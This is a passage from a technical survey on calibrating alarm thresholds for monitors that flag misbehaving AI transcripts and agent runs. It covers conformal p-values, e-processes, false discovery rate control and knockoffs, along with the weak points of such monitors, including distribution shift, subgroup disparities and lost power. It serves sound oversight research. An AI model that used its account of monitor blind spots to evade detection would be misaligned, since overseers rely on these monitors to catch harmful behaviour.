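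Scoring more transcripts doesn't average this bad luck away, because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that this dependence can raise the false alarm rate when an analyst combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Fisher's combination test, a standard method, assumes independent p-values. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a Fisher test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time, and the rate approaches 50% for still larger batches.

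The alternative is a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. The deployer chooses a confidence level, say 95%, and accepts that the remaining 5% of sets may lead to a false alarm rate above the limit. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives such a guarantee for conformal methods, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other losses. The 2021 procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. It then picks the least cautious threshold for which the bound is below the limit both there and at every more cautious threshold.

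The bound on false alarms comes from the binomial distribution. If the true false positive rate at some threshold were 1%, about 10 of 999 benign scores would lie above it on average. Four or fewer would lie above it in about 3% of calibration sets, and five or fewer in about 7%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%, the deployer can therefore allow at most four benign scores above the threshold, which means setting it at the fifth-highest benign score instead of the tenth.

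The drawback is that the monitor flags fewer transcripts, with a false positive rate that averages 0.5% instead of 1%. A larger calibration set narrows this gap. With 100,000 benign transcripts, the average is about 0.95%.

The choice of bound also matters a little. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation whenever the error is yes-or-no. Schirmer and colleagues use the looser Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which in this example would allow only three benign scores above the threshold. They could probably gain some power by switching to the exact calculation.

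A guarantee for most calibration sets also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, such as independent draws from one source. If someone sets aside one of 100 benign transcripts at random and calibrates on the other 99 with a 1% limit, the monitor flags the last transcript only if it has the highest score, which happens 1% of the time on average. But once the 99 are known, only one transcript can be left, so the monitor is either certain to flag it or certain not to.

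### Limiting misses instead

If the deployer has labelled examples of misbehaviour, the same calculation can limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues do this by calibrating on the unsafe examples alone. Suppose there are 99 of them and the monitor may miss at most 10% of similar cases. The deployer sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores and flags everything at or above it. The monitor then misses a new bad transcript only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 100, which by the rank argument has a probability of 10%.

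This amounts to a guarantee of at least 90% power, but it sets no limit on the false positive rate. In the earlier bell-curve example, the threshold with a 1% false positive rate caught 80% of bad transcripts. Catching 90% would mean lowering the threshold until it also flagged about 3% of benign transcripts, or 3,000 in 100,000.

A limit on false alarms rules out thresholds that are too low, and a limit on misses rules out those that are too high, so a deployer who sets both limits may have no threshold that satisfies them. More calibration data won't help much in that case, because the monitor's scores for good and bad transcripts overlap too much. The deployer needs a better monitor or looser limits.

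Labelled misbehaviour is also harder to obtain than benign traffic. The limit, like any measurement of power, applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the examples.

### How much benign data a threshold needs

A small calibration set cannot support a strict limit. The most cautious threshold that the data can supply is the highest benign score in the set. Its true false positive rate exceeds α only if every benign unit in the set happened to score below the level that a share α of all benign units exceed. Each unit does so with probability 1 − α, so with m independent units the chance is (1 − α) multiplied by itself m times. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

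m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

The averaged guarantee needs less calibration data. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the monitor can raise an alarm once n reaches 1/α − 1.

| Limit on false positive rate | Benign units needed, averaged guarantee | Benign units needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

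As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/α units. The numbers in the middle column are smaller, but at those sizes, 37% to 39% of calibration sets give a true rate above the limit.

These are the minimum numbers of benign units needed to set any threshold, and a useful threshold usually takes more. With 59 units and a 5% limit, one odd benign transcript with a very high score sets the threshold for everything. Gao reports that, at a 5% limit with 95% confidence, 100 benign units allowed a threshold at the second-highest score, and 372 allowed one at the twelfth-highest.

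Sadhuka and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They want the overall chance of a false alarm to stay below α even after counting the risk of an unlucky calibration set. They therefore allot nine tenths of α to the false alarm rate and one tenth to the chance that the calibration set gives a rate above this. For an overall limit of 1%, the calibration set needs at least 765 successful runs.

With too few calibration units, the monitor should issue no threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues' algorithm returns an infinite threshold, which no score can pass. Gao's test on an agent that operates business software through a web browser had only 23 independent benign units for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit, so none of the monitors could raise an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a false positive rate of zero. Deployers should also report abstentions on their dashboards,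 because a monitor that cannot raise alarms otherwise looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

### The alarm unit

The word "unit" in these calculations hides a decision. Suppose a monitor checks every tool call, and each check has a false positive rate of p on harmless work. If a task has k independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This gives the 40% mentioned earlier for ten checks at 5% each, and 64% for twenty. Without independence, the rate can be as high as kp. Gao points out that collecting more data on single tool calls doesn't solve this, because the false positive rate per call doesn't determine the rate per task.

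One fix is to divide the limit among the checks. If each of ten checks flags at most 0.5% of safe tasks, together they flag at most 5%, however the checks depend on one another. But the deployer must know in advance how many checks a task will have, and neighbouring steps often get similar scores, which makes the thresholds stricter than necessary.

Calibrating on whole tasks is better. For each benign task, the deployer records the highest score at any step and uses it as the task's only calibration score. A monitor flags a task at some point exactly when the task's maximum score passes the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this method to predict failures in robots. Its rank argument is that the maximum of a new successful episode is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration maxima, so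 the false alarm rate per episode is at most α.

The limit on false alarms holds for tasks with any number of steps, however the steps depend on each other, as long as new benign tasks vary as the calibration tasks did. The monitor can still act in real time because it raises the alarm at the first step that passes the threshold. However, the deployer has to count tasks rather than individual scores when working out how much data is enough. A calibration set of 299 tasks with twenty tool calls each contains 5,980 scores, but it counts as only 299 data points, just enough for a 1% limit.

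When the threshold is calibrated on maxima, long harmless tasks will probably cause more than their share of false alarms, because a long task gives the monitor more chances to produce a high score. Scores may also drift upwards or become noisier as a task goes on. The same robot study describes a threshold from an earlier monitor, SAFE, that changes during an episode. It follows the average score of successful episodes, with a wider margin at the points where their scores vary most.

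Someone also has to decide what counts as one task. Schirmer and colleagues count alarms per output sequence, but Gao notes that an agent may produce several sequences, or make several attempts, for one user request. The sensible unit is the one for which a false alarm has consequences. If an alarm on any attempt interrupts the user, the maximum should cover all the attempts.

### Adding up evidence during a run

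The maximum score in a run reflects only the most suspicious step. A run with five fairly suspicious steps may be worse than a run with one very suspicious step, even though its maximum is lower. Sequential testing accounts for this by accumulating evidence across steps.

The basic tool is the e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that the run is benign. An e-process is a measure of evidence updated after every step, whose average under the null hypothesis stays at or below 1 whatever rule the analyst uses to decide when to stop. On a benign run, it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that offers no advantage.

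Ville's inequality states that the chance of an e-process ever reaching 1/α is at most α when the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, describes it as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. To see why it holds, suppose the gambler stops playing on first reaching 1/α, or when the game ends. The average holding at that point is at most 1. If more than a share α of gamblers reached 1/α, the average would exceed α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible.

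A monitor can therefore raise an alarm whenever its e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit and 100 for a 1% limit. It can check after every step of a run of unknown length without correcting for the number of checks.

Sadhuka and colleagues build their method, E-valuator, on this result. Its null hypothesis is that an agent's run will end in success, and its measure of evidence is the density ratio

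M = (probability of the scores so far among failed runs) / (probability of the scores so far among successful runs).

This is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, recalculated at every step. Its average over successful runs is 1, because multiplying each possible ratio by the probability of those scores among successful runs cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities among failed runs, which add up to 1. The ratio is also the best choice in the sense that, in failed runs, its logarithm is on average at least as high as that of any other e-process, whenever the analyst stops.

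For example, suppose a step looks suspicious 10% of the time in successful runs and 40% of the time in failing ones, independently of the other steps. Each suspicious step multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each ordinary step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In successful runs the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, as required. With a 5% limit, the alarm goes off when M reaches 20. Two suspicious steps at the start bring M to 16, and a third brings it to 64 and sets off the alarm.

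The threshold of 1/α is often too strict for short runs. If the runs in this example have only three steps, M can reach 20 only when all three look suspicious. That happens in 0.1% of successful runs, far below the 5% limit, and in just 6.4% of failing ones. A threshold of 10 would flag every run with at least two suspicious steps, which is 2.8% of successful runs, still within the limit, and 35% of failing ones.

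In the gambler argument, the inequality has slack because some gamblers stop with more than 1/α and others still have money left when the game ends. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact equation for runs of limited length. The equation also covers processes that shrink on average.

### When the density ratio is an estimate

Nobody knows the true distributions of scores in successful and failed runs, so E-valuator has to estimate the ratio. For each step, it trains a classifier on labelled runs to predict success from the scores so far. Write g for the predicted probability of success and π for the share of all runs that succeed. By Bayes' rule,

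M ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

An estimated ratio may not be an e-process. Suppose that in the example above, the estimate put the share of suspicious steps in successful runs at 5% instead of the true 10%. A suspicious step would then multiply M by 8 and an ordinary step by about 0.63. The average factor in successful runs would be 1.37 instead of 1, and after ten steps the average of M would be about 23. Ville's inequality would no longer apply, so a threshold of 20 would no longer guarantee a limit on false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues saw this version of E-valuator exceed its limit in some tests.

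Sadhuka and colleagues fix the problem by calibrating the threshold. They set aside some successful runs that they did not use to train the classifiers, calculate the estimated ratio at every step, and record its maximum for each run. They then set the threshold with the binomial method described above. The false alarm rate stays within the limit for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, where δ is a small probability that the user chooses. This guarantee holds for any way of scoring a run step by step, so errors in the estimated ratio reduce power but do not invalidate it.

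The repaired method needs the same kind of data as calibrating on the maximum raw score and makes the same assumption that new runs resemble the old ones. The density ratio combines the steps better, but the deployer also needs labelled failures, and enough failures and successes to train the classifiers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much information the sequence of scores contains beyond its maximum.

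Schirmer and colleagues see it as a weakness that E-valuator can limit only false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could swap the two hypotheses and limit misses instead. The monitor would then treat every run as failing until it had enough evidence of success to clear it, and it would clear at most a chosen share of failing runs. But it could flag a run only after the run had ended without being cleared, which is too late to stop an agent from doing damage.

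### What the limit leaves open

**Power.** A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every limit on false alarms, and real monitors can end up this way by accident. At a 10% limit, *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures in language-model agents, raised no alerts on test data in 25 of 48 experimental runs. It sorts situations into a few risk levels, and successful agents reached the highest level so often that any valid threshold had to be set above it.

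Language models that give their suspicion as a number are prone to the same problem. ConformalGuard found that Claude used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. If 3% of benign items get the top score, no threshold can flag anything while keeping the false alarm rate within a 1% limit. Careless handling of ties can hide this. PrefixGuard's original code rounded scores in a way that caused tied items to be flagged, which raised both the false alarm rate and the share of failures it caught.

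Unnoticed misbehaviour in the calibration set also reduces detection power. If the bad transcripts score high, as they should, they raise the threshold. The false alarm limit still holds, but the monitor becomes less likely to catch similar transcripts later.

**Validity after a shift.** Like any frozen threshold, even a carefully calibrated conformal one can no longer guarantee its limit on false alarms when new benign items score differently from the calibration items. In the hostile-instruction test, where two monitors exceeded their 10% limit, Gao had 95% confidence that one monitor's false positive rate was below 8.9%, but that monitor flagged 14 of the 75 benign test cases. Gao calculated that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17% if the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Chance in the calibration set therefore probably doesn't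 explain the excess, and a larger set from the same source would not have solved the problem.

**Equal error rates across subgroups.** A 1% limit applies to the average over all benign traffic. If one group of users accounts for 5% of that traffic, the monitor could flag 20% of their harmless transcripts and nobody else's, and still meet the limit. In Gao's test, one monitor had an overall false positive rate of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but its rate was 14.3% on tasks that involved the messaging application Slack. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the difference suggests a possible problem but is not a reliable estimate of its size.

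The remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that a separate threshold for each group extends the averaged guarantee to every group, and GridAnchor sets separate thresholds for six types of claim. The monitor must be able to identify each item's group when scoring it, and every group needs its own calibration data. With 95% confidence and a 1% limit, each group needs 299 benign units, so six groups need 1,794, and a deployer with 1,000 can cover at most three.

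## Theory: limiting the share of flags that are false

A well-calibrated limit on the false positive rate can still leave reviewers with mostly false flags. In the earlier example with 100 bad transcripts in 100,000, 93% of flags were false at a 1% false positive rate. A stricter limit would lower that share, but the right limit depends on the base rate, which the deployer doesn't know. Methods that control the false discovery rate (FDR) avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the scores of the whole batch. The threshold is strict when few items look suspicious and looser when many do.

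### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It needs a p-value for each of the m items in a batch, and a limit α on the FDR.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with 2α/m, and in general the kth smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k that passes its comparison, and flag the k items with the smallest p-values.

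Here is the procedure on two batches of ten items with a 10% limit:

| k | Comparison value | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .01 | .001 | .05 |
| 2 | .02 | .008 | .15 |
| 3 | .03 | .012 | .25 |
| 4 | .04 | .030 | .35 |
| 5 | .05 | .041 | .45 |
| 6 | .06 | .2 | .55 |
| 7 | .07 | .35 | .65 |
| 8 | .08 | .5 | .75 |
| 9 | .09 | .7 | .85 |
| 10 | .10 | .9 | .95 |

The procedure flags five items in the first batch, where the fifth p-value is the last to pass, and none in the second, where no p-value passes. A rule that flags the top 10% would flag one item in each batch, even though the p-values in the second batch are spread out just as benign p-values should be.

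An item can fail its own comparison and still get a flag. If the .030 in the first batch were .045, the fourth smallest p-value would be .041, which is too high, but the fifth would be .045, which passes, so the procedure would still flag all five.

The comparison values come from an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If a monitor flags everything with a p-value of at most t, the expected number of false flags is at most mt. Dividing mt by the actual number of flags gives the estimate. In the first batch, a cut-off of .05 produces five flags, of which at most 10 × .05 = 0.5 are expected to be false, so the estimated share is 0.5/5, or 10%.

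If the p-values are independent, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below α times the benign share of the batch. To prove this, let R be the number of flags the procedure would raise if a particular benign item's p-value were 0. The procedure flags that item exactly when its real p-value is at most αR/m, and it then raises R flags in total, because lowering the p-value of an already flagged item doesn't change the number of flags. R depends only on the other items, so given R, the chance of this false flag is at most αR/m. The flag adds 1/R to the false share, so on average the item adds at most α/m. Summing over all benign items gives the bound.

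In an entirely clean batch, every flag is false, so the false share is 100% if there are any flags and 0% if there are none. A 10% limit therefore allows a clean batch to produce flags up to 10% of the time. The table below compares this limit with the frozen threshold. It uses the same bell curves as before and assumes the deployer has enough benign data to calculate very small p-values accurately.

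| Misbehaving transcripts | Flags, frozen 1% threshold | True flags, frozen 1% threshold | Flags, 10% FDR limit | True flags, 10% FDR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | none in at least 90% of batches | 0 |
| 100 | about 1,079 | 80 | about 19 | 17 |
| 1,000 | about 1,790 | 800 | about 500 | 450 |

The FDR limit makes the number of flags informative and wastes little of reviewers' time, but it lowers power from 80% to 17% when 100 transcripts are bad. Power rises to 45% when 1,000 are bad, because the p-value cut-off loosens from about 0.002% to 0.05%. Under fixed-fraction flagging, by contrast, coverage fell as misbehaviour spread.

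### What the average hides

The FDR is an average over batches that counts a batch without flags as zero. Suppose a deployer runs the procedure for 100 weeks and the model misbehaves in two of them. About 10 of the 98 clean weeks may still produce flags, all of them false. Even if the monitor catches the misbehavior in both bad weeks, only 2 of the 12 weeks with flags contain a true one. The procedure still keeps the FDR within its limit, but the base-rate problem now applies to whole weeks instead of single transcripts.

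The limit also applies only to the full set of flags. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) points out that discarding some flags afterwards can raise the FDR. If 2 of 20 flags are false and a later filter keeps only five, both false flags may be among them, which would raise the false share from 10% to 40%. Companies that put further filters between the monitor and the reviewer, as GovAI describes, would have to check the false share again after the last filter.

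Staged attacks cause a related problem. If a company mixes 90 of them into live traffic and the monitor flags them all, a 10% limit on the share of false flags allows about 10 false flags, so every flag on real traffic could be false. The company should leave staged attacks out of the batch when it sets the threshold.

### P-values that share a calibration set

The proof above assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set are not independent. If the benign transcripts in that set happen to have low scores, every new transcript looks more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues showed that this dependence breaks Fisher's combination test, but they also proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR.

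The procedure might not keep the false share within its limit if benign items tended to get small p-values when no other items did. A false flag makes the false share 100% if it is the only flag, but 5% if it is one of twenty. A shared calibration set helps because an unlucky set makes many p-values small at once. Among batches with only benign items, this concentrates the false flags in fewer batches.

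The formal property is positive regression dependence on a subset. It concerns every condition that stays true when p-values rise, such as "the procedure flags at most three items". For each benign item, the probability of such a condition given that item's p-value must not fall as the p-value rises.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that conformal p-values have this property. The proof adds one benign new item to the n calibration items and, for each other new item, counts how many of these n + 1 scores are at least as high as that item's score. Whatever the counts are, the benign item is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. If its rank drops while the counts stay fixed, its p-value rises. When the benign item drops below another new item, a calibration item must take its place above that item to keep the count the same, so the other item's p-value rises by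 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the other item's p-value stays the same, so no p-value falls.

This version of the theorem assumes that the items are independent and that no scores are tied. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the calibration items and the new benign ones be exchangeable, given the misbehaving ones.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a deployer with an unlucky set may see false flags in far more than 10% of clean weeks. Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values enough to make them valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, one version of their adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values are also independent,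 so the simple proof applies again.

### How much benign data it takes

Controlling the FDR needs far more benign data than controlling the false positive rate. The procedure can flag k of m items only if their p-values are at most αk/m. The smallest conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the deployer needs

n + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

With 10,000 new transcripts and a 10% limit, this gives:

| Transcripts flagged | Highest p-value allowed | Benign transcripts needed |
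|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 99,999 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99 |

These are bare minimums. With 9,999 benign transcripts in the calibration set, the procedure can flag ten new transcripts only if all ten score higher than every calibration transcript. With 99,999, it can still flag them if up to nine calibration transcripts score higher. Adjusting for unlucky calibration sets raises the minimum for ten flags from 9,999 to about 46,000.

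Dividing through by m shows that the number of benign transcripts needed depends on the share of the batch that the monitor flags. If 0.1% of transcripts misbehave, even a perfect monitor needs 9,999 benign transcripts to apply a 10% limit on the share of flags that are false, whether the batch covers a day or a year. A 1% limit on the false positive rate needed only 99. A deployer who suspects one product could test its traffic as a separate batch, where misbehaviour would make up a larger share. The deployer would have to decide this before looking at the scores.

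Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, compared the procedure with an ideal version that knows the exact distribution of benign scores. In their simulations, the two had similar power once n reached about m/(αk), where k is the number of items the ideal version could detect. Five or ten benign examples were enough when a large part of the batch was abnormal, but rare abnormal items require more. They also prove that when n is well below m, no method based only on the batch and the benign sample can control the FDR and match the ideal version for every possible distribution.

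AdaDetect, a method by Marandon and colleagues, trains the score on the new batch itself. It splits the benign data in two and trains a classifier to distinguish one half from a mixture of the other half and the new items. Since only the new items can contain misbehaviour, the classifier learns to give high scores to whatever is unusual about them. The method then calculates p-values from the benign half in the mixture. The training labels don't show which items in the mixture came from that half, so new benign items remain exchangeable with them and the FDR limit holds even if the classifier is poor.

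This could help detect new kinds of misbehaviour, for which a deployer has no labelled examples. Marandon and colleagues tested the method on images and astronomical data, including handwritten nines hidden among fours. On AI transcripts, the classifier would learn any difference between the new batch and the old benign data, including a harmless change in what users ask for.

### Weights for a changed mix of traffic

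Some harmless changes are easy to correct for. Suppose 20% of the calibration transcripts involve coding, but 60% of new traffic does. If benign transcripts of each type still score as they used to, the deployer can give each calibration transcript a weight equal to its type's new share divided by its old share. Coding transcripts get 60/20 = 3 and the others get 40/80 = 0.5. The p-value becomes

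p = (new item's weight + weight of calibration items scoring at least as high) / (new item's weight + weight of all calibration items).

With 1,000 calibration transcripts, the weights add up to 1,000. If two coding transcripts and four others score higher than a new coding transcript, the new transcript's p-value is (3 + 6 + 2)/1,003, or about 1.1%. Without weights it would be 7/1,001, or 0.7%. The smallest p-value a coding transcript can get also triples, to 3/1,003, so the deployer needs more data in the categories that have grown.

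Weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that guarantees the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR). Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès found that the procedure controlled the FDR in all their experiments with weighted p-values, but could not prove that it always would. Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that it does not always do so. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration items, 8 new items and a 10% limit, the FDR is 11.4%.

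That example is extreme, since its largest weight is 137 times its smallest. It also concerns a different task, selecting items whose unknown outcome passes a threshold. Outlier detection is closer to monitoring, and Lim finds that in an idealised model of it, the main cause of the excess disappears when the weights are modest and the calibration set is large.

Lim offers a rule of thumb for any of these tasks. Let B be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. When B was at most a tenth of n, no configuration in Lim's searches exceeded the limit by more than a fraction 0.17 × √(Bm/(nα)) of that limit. The coding example has B = 6. With m = 1,000 new transcripts, n = 100,000 calibration transcripts and a limit of α = 10%, the rule gives an FDR at most 13% above the limit, or about 11.3%. A cautious deployer could run the procedure at 8.8% instead to bring the rule's estimate back to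 10%. Lim also proves a similar bound, but it is about ten times looser. Jin and Candès's own procedure, weighted conformalized selection, controls the FDR exactly.

All these results assume the weights are known. Weighting also cannot make old calibration data valid again after an update that changes how benign transcripts of the same type score, as in Shire and Kim's experiments.

### E-values and arbitrary dependence

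Transcripts can depend on each other for reasons unrelated to the calibration set, such as when one user produces hundreds of them or several copies of an agent work on the same project. If the dependence can take any form, the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its limit by a factor of roughly log m, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). The classic correction divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 100 items this sum is about 5.2, so a 10% limit becomes 1.9%.

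Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, showed that e-values need no correction. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the top k. With 100 hypotheses (m = 100) and a 10% limit (α = 0.1), flagging one hypothesis requires an e-value of at least 1,000, while flagging ten requires at least 100 for each.

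The proof, which *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) also sets out, has three steps. If e-BH raises R flags, each flagged item has an e-value of at least m/(αR). Each false flag adds 1/R to the false share, and 1/R is at most α/m times that item's e-value. A benign item's e-value averages at most 1, so each benign item adds at most α/m on average, and all of them together add at most α. The proof needs no assumption about how the items depend on one another, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the items are dependent.

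This argument only requires the benign items' average e-values to sum to at most m. *Active multiple testing* therefore describes every FDR-controlling procedure as a case of e-BH. If a procedure keeps the FDR below α, we can give each item it flags a value of m/(αR) and every other item 0. The benign items' values then sum to at most m on average, and e-BH applied to all the values flags the same items as the original procedure.

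The drawback of e-BH is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the FDR of e-BH is often far below its target, so the procedure misses discoveries it could have made without exceeding that target. The loss is severe when a deployer has only p-values and converts them to e-values. Under one valid conversion, e = 1/√p − 1, an item needs a p-value of about one in a million to reach an e-value of 1,000, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag it at one in a thousand. Wang and Ramdas therefore recommend e-values mainly where they arise naturally or where a valid p-value is hard to construct.

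Monitoring an agent step by step is one such case, because an e-process already gives an e-value for each run. With a 10% limit on false alarms, a single run triggers an alarm when its e-value reaches 10, but if e-BH flags only one of 100 runs under a 10% limit on the FDR, that run's e-value must reach 1,000. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) studies the use of e-BH with e-processes, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies e-BH to claims about how a model behaves.

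### Deciding before the batch is complete

A monitor that has to stop an agent cannot wait until the end of the week to sort a batch, so it needs an online procedure, which decides about each item as it arrives. In the online version of e-BH, the deployer gives each future item a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. An item with weight γ is flagged if its e-value is at least 1/(αγk), where k is the number of flags so far, including this one. If every weight is 1/m, the thresholds are the same as in ordinary e-BH.

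Madras and colleagues point out that the deployer must fix the weights in advance. If a deployer plans for 10,000 items and only 5,000 arrive, the threshold for each item was twice as high as necessary. In a stream with no end, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so later items need stronger evidence to be flagged unless earlier flags have raised k.

There are also online procedures for p-values, and Marandon and colleagues note that some of them work under the positive dependence that conformal p-values have. Another option is to add each item to the calibration set after scoring it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the p-values are then independent if all the data are exchangeable. But this would also add misbehaving items to a calibration set that is meant to be benign.

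### The knockoff filter

FDR control can also help a deployer choose what a monitor should read. Suppose a deployer has labelled transcripts and 200 candidate signals, such as probe readings, reply lengths and counts of tool calls. Some signals help predict misbehaviour even when the others are known, and the rest are useless. The knockoff filter selects signals while limiting the expected share of useless ones among those it selects. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the filter for linear regression and applied it to HIV data to look for mutations associated with drug resistance.

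The filter starts by building a fake copy of each signal, called a knockoff, without using the labels. If signals A and B have a correlation of 0.6, then fake A must have a correlation of 0.6 with both B and fake B. Fake A should resemble A as little as these constraints allow, so that the filter can distinguish the two.

A learning algorithm then receives all 400 signals. Barber and Candès use the lasso, a form of regression with an adjustable penalty that keeps most signals out of the model. As the penalty falls, signals enter one by one, and the more useful ones tend to enter earlier. Let Z be the penalty at which a real signal enters, and Z′ the penalty at which its fake enters. The pair's score, W, has the size of the larger of Z and Z′, and is positive if the real signal entered first and negative if the fake did.

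A useful signal should enter well before its fake, which gives a large positive W. A useless signal is no better than its fake, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. The number of useless signals with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many have W at or above t. The filter selects every signal with W ≥ T, where T is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of signals with W ≤ −t) / (number of signals with W ≥ t) ≤ α.

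If 25 signals have W at or above t and one has W at or below −t, the estimated false share is (1 + 1)/25 = 8%, which is within a 10% limit.

The extra 1 in the numerator is needed to control the FDR. Suppose all 200 signals are useless. The W with the largest absolute value is then positive half the time. When it is positive, the estimate at that point would be 0/1 = 0 without the extra 1, so the filter would select at least one useless signal at least half the time. Barber and Candès's basic version leaves out the 1 and controls only a modified FDR, which adds 1/α to the number of selections in the denominator. The version with the 1, which they call knockoff+, controls the FDR itself.

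To see why the guarantee survives a search for the best threshold, consider the ratio

(useless signals with W ≥ t) / (1 + useless signals with W ≤ −t).

When t is low enough to include every signal, fair coin flips decide the two counts, and the ratio's average is at most 1. With two useless signals, for example, the average is 0.75. Barber and Candès show that the average cannot rise as t increases, even if the filter's stopping point depends on the data examined so far. The actual share of flags that are false at T is at most α times this ratio, so its average is at most α.

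### Ten selections or none

Because the numerator is at least 1, a 10% limit requires at least ten selections. If one negative W is past the threshold, it requires at least 20. A 5% limit requires at least 20 even with no negatives. Luo and colleagues call this the threshold phenomenon. If only six of the 200 signals are useful, knockoff+ will usually select nothing at a 10% limit, however strong the six are.

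They illustrate it with 200 simulated clinical trials of five drugs each, in which 10 of the 1,000 drugs work. At a 20% limit, knockoffs find many more of the working drugs than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does, because the lasso uses the fact that most drugs do nothing. At stricter limits, knockoffs fail. Luo and colleagues' solution, calibrated knockoffs, calculates how much of the error limit the filter leaves unused and applies the remainder to a separate test of each unselected signal. This version can select fewer than ten signals and outperforms both other methods in the simulation.

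Highly correlated signals are also a problem because they can force each fake to be almost identical to its original. Even a strong signal then scores higher than its fake only about half the time. Signals from the same model activations may well have this problem, and calibrated knockoffs only partly solve it.

The original filter also assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise, and that there are more observations than features. A yes-or-no label for misbehaviour does not fit that model well. A later version, model-X knockoffs, allows any relationship between features and outcome but requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. For 200 signals from a language model, someone would have to estimate that distribution, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate the estimate is.

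### From choosing signals to flagging transcripts

Standard knockoffs select signals for a monitor to use and do not flag transcripts. If the knockoff filter selects 25 signals with an estimated false share of 8%, about two of them are probably useless. The deployer cannot infer from this how many of the monitor's flags will be false. The deployer still has to combine the signals into a score and calibrate a threshold on fresh transcripts, because the transcripts used to select the signals are no longer exchangeable with new traffic.

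To flag transcripts in the same way, the deployer would need something to play the part of the fakes. Known benign transcripts can do this. A procedure called counting knockoffs, which Asaf Weinstein and colleagues published in 2017 for choosing features, compares real scores with a pool of null scores instead of pairing each one with its own fake. Marandon and colleagues apply it to individual items, with n benign calibration items as the pool and m new items. It estimates the false share above a threshold t as

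m/(n + 1) × (1 + benign calibration items scoring at least t) / (new items scoring at least t).

With 9,999 benign transcripts and 10,000 new ones, the first factor is 1. If 25 new transcripts and one benign calibration transcript score above t, the estimate is again 2/25 = 8%. Marandon and colleagues show that this procedure flags the same items as Benjamini–Hochberg with conformal p-values. Deployers can therefore already run the closest knockoff counterpart to a misbehaviour detector without building any fakes.

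The equivalence also explains how much benign data the procedure needs. With equal numbers of benign and new transcripts, a 10% limit allows either no flags or at least ten, for the same reason as in the knockoff filter. If the deployer increases the number of benign transcripts to 99,999, the first factor drops to 0.1 and the procedure can flag a single transcript.

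## Experiments on alarms for single transcripts and agent runs

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms only if new benign items score like the calibration items, and it does not guarantee any power, the share of harmful items that trigger an alarm. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate and power by fixing the model and threshold, then counting alarms on fresh data. In most such tests, the false alarm rate is near or below its target. Power ranges from zero to almost 100%, and depends more on the quality of the score than on the method used to set the threshold.

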